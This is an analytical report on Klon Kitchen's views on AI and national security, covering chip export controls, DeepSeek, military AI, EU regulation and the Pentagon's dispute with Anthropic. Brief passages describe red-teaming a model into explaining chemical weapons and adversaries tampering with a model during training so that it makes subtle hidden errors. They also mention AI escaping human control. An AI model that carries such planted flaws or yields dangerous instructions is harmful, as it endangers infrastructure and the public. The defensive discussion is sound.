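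Kitchen does not seem to have published an article or testified about DeepSeek, the H20, the H200 or chip sales to China in 2025 or 2026, though he may have discussed them in his newsletter. His statements from 2023 suggest that he would oppose selling the H200 to China, but he had not been advising technology companies for long when he made them, and his view may have changed.

### Cloud access and the Gulf

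In 2023 Kitchen called "limiting Chinese cloud services" an excellent next step after the chip controls. He was talking about China's access to GPUs, so he probably meant stopping Chinese companies from renting through the cloud the chips they were not allowed to buy. Renting lets a developer in Beijing train a model on chips in Malaysia without anyone shipping a processor to China. The phrase could also mean keeping Chinese cloud companies out of Western markets.

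The government took more than three years to close this gap. In June 2026 CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) still called it "glaring" because cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers' identities. In May BIS had issued guidance on a related problem, the use of chips by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries on behalf of a parent in China. On November 15 it announced a rule on renting remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

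The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have about the same score, to train the model that made it famous. A Chinese developer could no longer rent a cluster of that size from a data center with newly bought chips unless the chips' supplier had a licence.

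Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. It makes an exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data center deals contestable. The rule may also be hard to enforce, because the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and a Chinese customer can hide behind a company in another country.

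Kitchen returned to cloud computing in 2024. George Mason University's list of his work includes three AEI articles from that year: *The UAE's AI Dreams* in March, *Tech Tensions and AI Boom: A Double-Edged Sword for the Middle East* in April, and *The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing* in July. The titles show that he saw both promise and danger in the Gulf's AI plans, but not how many chips he thought the US should sell to the region, or on what terms.

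The Gulf states have the cheap energy and money that AI data centers need, but they also do business with China. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, therefore calls the UAE a "critical test case" for American chip policy. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024 and received a seat on its board. War on the Rocks' *Data Centers Are the New Military Bases* says that White House officials welcomed the deal because it pushed G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei. If G42 honors the deal, the United States gained more by selling on conditions than it would have by refusing, which might have sent the company back to Huawei.

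The November rule restores license requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the US government can still set conditions there. Because of war, American companies that put thousands of chips in the Gulf now have to consider missiles as well as Chinese customers. After attacks in March and April 2026, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, wrote that the region's governments would have to plan for the physical defense of their computing.

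### Whether the controls work

The best evidence that the controls slow China is that its AI companies are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that China's top models trailed American ones by several months or more. He said a lack of computing power was holding back Chinese labs, especially startups. He blamed both the export controls and a shortage of capital, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

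DeepSeek is also the best evidence that Chinese companies adapt to export controls. It released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and its iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its engineers had written their software to get around the H800's slow connections and use less computing power for each answer. They had a stronger reason to do this than American engineers, who could buy better chips.

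Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the opposite lessons observers drew from DeepSeek's success. Some concluded that the controls had failed, since a company without the best chips had built a competitive model. Others replied that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that China could no longer legally buy, so the controls needed more time and should also cover the H20. The second reading fits the facts better. DeepSeek's success shows what good engineers can do with chips slightly below the best, but it is little evidence of what they could do without them. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's efficient methods and run them on many more chips.

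It is less certain whether the controls will produce a strong Chinese chip industry. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took China's order against buying Nvidia chips as a sign that China had advanced far enough to do without them. But a government can also order companies to buy worse products to build up an industry, and the speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said China did not plan to match the H200 for another two years. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's chips, but the limits on chipmaking equipment have also made it harder for Huawei to supply them.

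### The comparison at the end of 2026

The United States still leads in algorithms, but by less than Kitchen expected. The Washington Examiner reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in early 2026, down from a double-digit gap. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. Anyone can download them, including American companies, and no export control can stop a business in Brazil or Indonesia from building on them. Kitchen compares what each country needs to build a good model, but he leaves out which country can get the rest of the world to use its models. China's free models give it a serious advantage there.

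Some of their quality may come from American models. In an article for The Dispatch in spring 2026, which Rosen quotes, Kitchen wrote that China, Russia and North Korea were "extracting what's already available from other AI models". Developers can do this by training a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Distillation needs far fewer chips than training a model from scratch, so chip controls do little to prevent it. But it works best for catching up, because it depends on someone else's better model.

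On data neither country has a clear lead, since censorship has not ruined Chinese models and outsiders can't see who has better military data.

Hardware is now the clearest American advantage, though Kitchen would have called it a toss-up in 2022. China could still reduce that advantage by cutting off Taiwan, and Washington could reduce it by licensing enough sales to give Chinese developers the computing power they lack.

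## Military AI, cyberattacks and AI regulation, from 2023

The House hearing of July 18, 2023, where Kitchen said the United States could pull ahead of China, was mainly about what the armed forces should do with AI. He called AI, and generative AI in particular, a "national security lifeline", mainly on economic grounds.

### Growth and the defense budget

Kitchen argued that the United States had for years spent too little on its armed forces for what it asked of them. American arms makers were struggling to supply Ukraine. He thought growth from AI could pay for a stronger military. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or roughly double that if companies also built it into the software they already used.

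The estimate supports his argument less than its size suggests. It covers the whole world, including China, and describes what AI could add if businesses adopt it widely. If the United States received a quarter of the gain, roughly its share of world output, its economy would grow by $650 billion to $1.1 trillion a year. The country spends about 3 percent of its output on defense, so at that rate the military would get another $20 billion to $33 billion, a useful but modest addition to a budget of more than $800 billion.

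Congress could give defense a larger share, but growth doesn't require it to. In the 1990s the economy grew strongly while military spending fell. AI will also make China richer, so the United States gains militarily only if it benefits more than China does or spends more of the proceeds on defense.

### Hackers, propaganda and supply lines

Kitchen listed cyberattacks first among the near-term dangers in his written statement. AI can look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them without a person directing each step, so attackers can move faster and hit many targets at once, leaving defenders less time to respond. He also expected AI to help attackers adapt to defenses and write more convincing phishing emails.

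At the hearing he added that small groups would get these tools too. He agreed with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI that AI would be as strategically important as nuclear weapons. But private companies develop AI for commercial use and release much of it openly, which he called "instant proliferation", according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript.

Much of this has since happened. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Some attackers used cheap open models. In December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world. Kitchen was right about speed, scale and how widely the tools would spread. He was less right in also expecting new kinds of attack. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more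 persistent but not new, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

His account of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, was weaker. He told the committee that the war in Ukraine had held ransomware back, because the Russian government had put criminal gangs to work against Ukraine, and that it would surge again once the war slowed. But ransom payments reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023, while the war was still going on, according to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

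Kitchen also expected generative AI to greatly increase disinformation. It lets anyone produce convincing fake videos and articles at almost no cost and tailor them to a reader's beliefs, and he thought hostile governments would use it to influence elections and weaken trust in American institutions. He was right that fakes would become cheap, but he offered no evidence that they had changed votes, and a government can publish many false posts that few people read or believe. The risk to trust is easier to accept, because people who know that any video may be fake can also dismiss the real ones.

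When Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Kitchen answered "a simply more effective and efficient enemy". He expected AI to change supply chains and military logistics first, and quoted a line he attributed to General Pershing, that infantry wins battles but logistics wins wars. Slotkin replied that after watching the Russian army in Ukraine she would gladly invest in better logistics.

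Kitchen's most useful point about military AI was probably about logistics. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, for example, would depend on getting troops, fuel and ammunition across a strait about 100 miles wide, and better planning could matter as much as a new missile. The same uses of AI would help American forces. Wang said that moving fuel and other supplies had been one of the largest causes of military casualties, which self-driving vehicles could reduce.

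The third witness, Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, gave more examples in *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (2023). AI can predict when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it in time. It can also use data from wearable sensors to spot fatigue in soldiers before it leads to an injury. Army soldiers spend more than 10 million days a year on restricted duty because of muscle and joint injuries. Intelligence agencies could use AI to translate and search reports much faster than analysts can.

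### Opaque decisions and lethal autonomy

Kitchen listed four longer-term problems. AI will produce more knowledge than people can easily check or interpret. It will sometimes give correct answers without anyone understanding how it reached them. People will be tempted to defer to it because of its good record, even in situations unlike those in its training data. Armed forces may also build weapons that find and attack targets without direct human control. He called this lethal autonomy and thought it was perhaps the most contentious of the four.

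He described these problems separately, but in war they would make each other worse. An AI system might recommend a target to an officer who cannot read all the intelligence behind the recommendation or follow the system's reasoning, but who knows that the system is usually right. With a minute to decide, most officers would approve. Requiring human approval for every attack would then offer little protection, even though the weapon would not formally be autonomous.

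Kitchen wanted international cooperation, clear guidelines and respect for the laws of war, which few people in Washington would oppose, but he did not say whether the United States should build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, updated that January, permits them if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kitchen did not say whether he thought this was enough. Mahmoudian was more definite, telling the committee that when a system is lethal, "we do not want the AI to make the decision."

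### Starting before the safeguards are complete

In an answer to Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, Kitchen urged Congress to treat all these risks as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved", according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He said that safeguards "really do" matter, but that the government should not have to perfect them before it begins, because it would miss the chance to get ahead if it waited.

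Mahmoudian wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster too. She complained that slow purchasing could leave it with tools out of date on arrival, because their training data no longer matched the world. But she also said developers had often treated ethics as a secondary concern and ended up harming the people they meant to help. She wanted governance to cover a system's whole life, from collecting the data to monitoring the finished product. Methods for finding bias and explaining decisions already existed, she wrote, but few developers used them.

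When Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, suggested that human oversight would limit how widely the military could use AI, she replied that a standard process would make it easier to approve one system after another. The Pentagon did not yet have one. It had published its ethical principles for AI in 2020, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in June 2023 that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, according to C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023).

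Kitchen and Mahmoudian would disagree about a system that is ready before its safeguards are. Kitchen's rule is sensible for software that schedules truck repairs, since a mistake does little harm and somebody can correct it the next day, but it is dangerous for a weapon that chooses its own targets. He called for doing things "well and carefully" but did not say how to tell which systems could start early.

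Wang suggested a more practical rule, that the Pentagon test every system against its ethical principles before buying it. Scale AI had an interest in this because it also sold testing. According to the National Security Institute's list of articles mentioning Kitchen, C4ISRNET reported in February 2024 that the company would evaluate large language models for the Pentagon. Still, Wang's rule would let the Pentagon buy harmless software quickly and hold back a weapon that failed its tests.

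### General AI and human control

Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the witnesses that Elon Musk expected artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a human, in five or six years. Kitchen called that timeline "aspirational". He expected models to become more capable and flexible, and noted that they sometimes learned to do things nobody had trained them to do. Mahmoudian also doubted that artificial general intelligence would take only five years. Wang thought the concept was poorly defined and pointed out that current systems struggled even with basic math.

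Musk's period runs from 2028 to 2029, so nobody can yet say who was right. But the doubts now look weaker, because AI systems have gone from failing at arithmetic to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Kitchen's view of flexible, general-purpose models has held up better than his doubt about the date.

Kitchen said almost nothing about AI escaping human control. Gallagher, the chairman, raised it in his opening remarks, when he wondered whether the machines "might somehow take power". Kitchen's written statement comes closest to the subject when it warns about losing human control over life-and-death decisions in war. Nearly all the dangers he described begin with a person who wants to do harm, such as a hacker or a foreign intelligence officer. This focus fits his career in counterterrorism, but it leaves out systems that do something their users never wanted,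 a problem his remark about unexpected abilities gave him a reason to consider.

### Regulatory interoperability and the EU AI Act

Kitchen's main complaint about regulation in 2023 concerned Europe. He told the subcommittee that "military interoperability is going to be predicated on regulatory interoperability", meaning allied forces could work together only if their countries' technology rules were compatible. Private companies build most AI and sell it in many countries. If European rules make a product too costly or risky to sell there, the company may change it or keep it out of Europe. European and American forces could then have different systems that do not share data easily.

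He thought the EU's proposed AI Act would have this effect. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Kitchen called it "overly prescriptive" and said small companies would find it hardest to pay for compliance. He cited a public letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that innovative businesses might leave. He also objected to European plans to keep data inside the EU, and told the subcommittee that Europe seemed to think it had to decouple from American technology to build its own.

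The best objection to Kitchen's argument is that the Act does not apply to AI developed or used only for military purposes. The European Commission included that exemption in its first draft in 2021, but Kitchen did not mention it. His argument may still partly hold, because armies increasingly adapt commercial products, and European armies may be unable to do so with those of a company that has left the European market. But he gave no example of a European technology rule that had hindered a joint operation. He also assumed that Europe would adjust its rules to match America's, though Washington could have moved toward the European approach instead.

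The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web. But European leaders have moved some way toward Kitchen's view. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Social Europe's *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* criticizes a "fixation on deregulation" that followed a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister.

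Europe has moved further away from American technology anyway. According to CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, the EU has begun to consider whether it could give up American technology altogether. The paper traces European reluctance back at least to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A May commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Europeans can no longer count on Washington to defend them, yet still depend on American cloud services and AI. Kitchen was right to worry about a split, but it now stems more from distrust of the US government than from the AI Act's paperwork, and lighter European rules would not remove that distrust.

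### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Three days later, in a Wall Street Journal article titled *AI Is a National-Security Danger*, Kitchen welcomed the order as "a clarion call for a new era of responsibility". He had argued at the hearing that AI was both a danger and a "lifeline", though the two sound like opposites.

Kitchen most liked the order's emphasis on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do dangerous things so that the developer can prevent them. He gave the example of a chemical company that uses a language model to manage its research. A disgruntled employee might get the model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, then publish the instructions. Hackers might take over the model and use it for other crimes. Kitchen wanted companies to keep looking for such misuse as part of ordinary business, and repeated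 that the task was to manage risk rather than solve it. He also advised them to seek outside expertise, which Beacon sells.

He overstated the order's reach when he wrote that any company "dabbling in AI" would have to work out in advance how people might misuse it. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and at first it covered only models trained with more computing power than almost any existing model had used. A chemical company that only used somebody else's model did not have to report.

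Kitchen's support for the order is compatible with much of his criticism of the AI Act. The order's testing provisions dealt mainly with threats to security and public safety, and companies could release a model without official approval. The Act covers many civilian uses and requires some systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale. Someone who thinks safeguards should not delay a useful technology could reasonably prefer the order.

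But he worried about what the AI Act would cost small companies, while praising an American order that, as he read it, would make nearly every company using AI plan for misuse. The final version of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them by trying to make them misbehave, much as he wanted American companies to do. By the end of 2024 the two sets of rules had become fairly similar on this point, which was what he meant by regulatory interoperability.

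President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so Washington created this part of the gap between American and European rules. Trump signed a new executive order on AI in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *National Security* page. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord resembles what Kitchen recommended to companies in 2023, though he had welcomed a legal requirement.

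### The Pentagon, Anthropic and Kitchen's later views

Kitchen's most recent substantial text on AI safety was *AI and National Security*, an undated piece that appeared by May 2025. He wrote it for Kyndryl, a company that runs computer systems for large businesses. Kitchen told executives that the private sector was "the front line" of national security. He warned that an enemy could tamper with a model during training so that it made subtle errors that might go unnoticed until a power grid or a transport network failed. He advised companies to protect their training data, test models against attack and watch for odd behavior in models already in use. He also suggested hiring firms that specialize in geopolitical intelligence. The byline gives his AEI post but does not mention Beacon.

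The questions Kitchen left open in 2023 became urgent in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude was then the only leading AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access and threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

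The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). A federal appeals court upheld the label around the end of September, though the wider legal dispute continued. In *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’*, Wright (2026) describes the central issue as who should have the final say over how the military uses American technology.

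No public comment by Kitchen on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has come to light. He had earlier written in the Wall Street Journal that the government had in effect made the AI industry part of the national security apparatus, "whether it likes it or not", which sounds closer to the Pentagon's side. But he had also argued that Washington, unlike Beijing, should win companies over with contracts and shared intelligence, and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic goes against that. Kitchen never said what limits he wanted on autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether he would find Anthropic's refusal reasonable.

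Kitchen also does not appear to have published a view on Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that the US government blocked in June 2026, and his opinion of the White House accord is unclear. He does not seem to have commented on proposals for federal law to override state AI laws either. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final bill, and Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill (Bullock, 2025). Kitchen's argument for compatible rules among allies might lead him to favor a single standard at home, though it does not settle how strict that standard should be.
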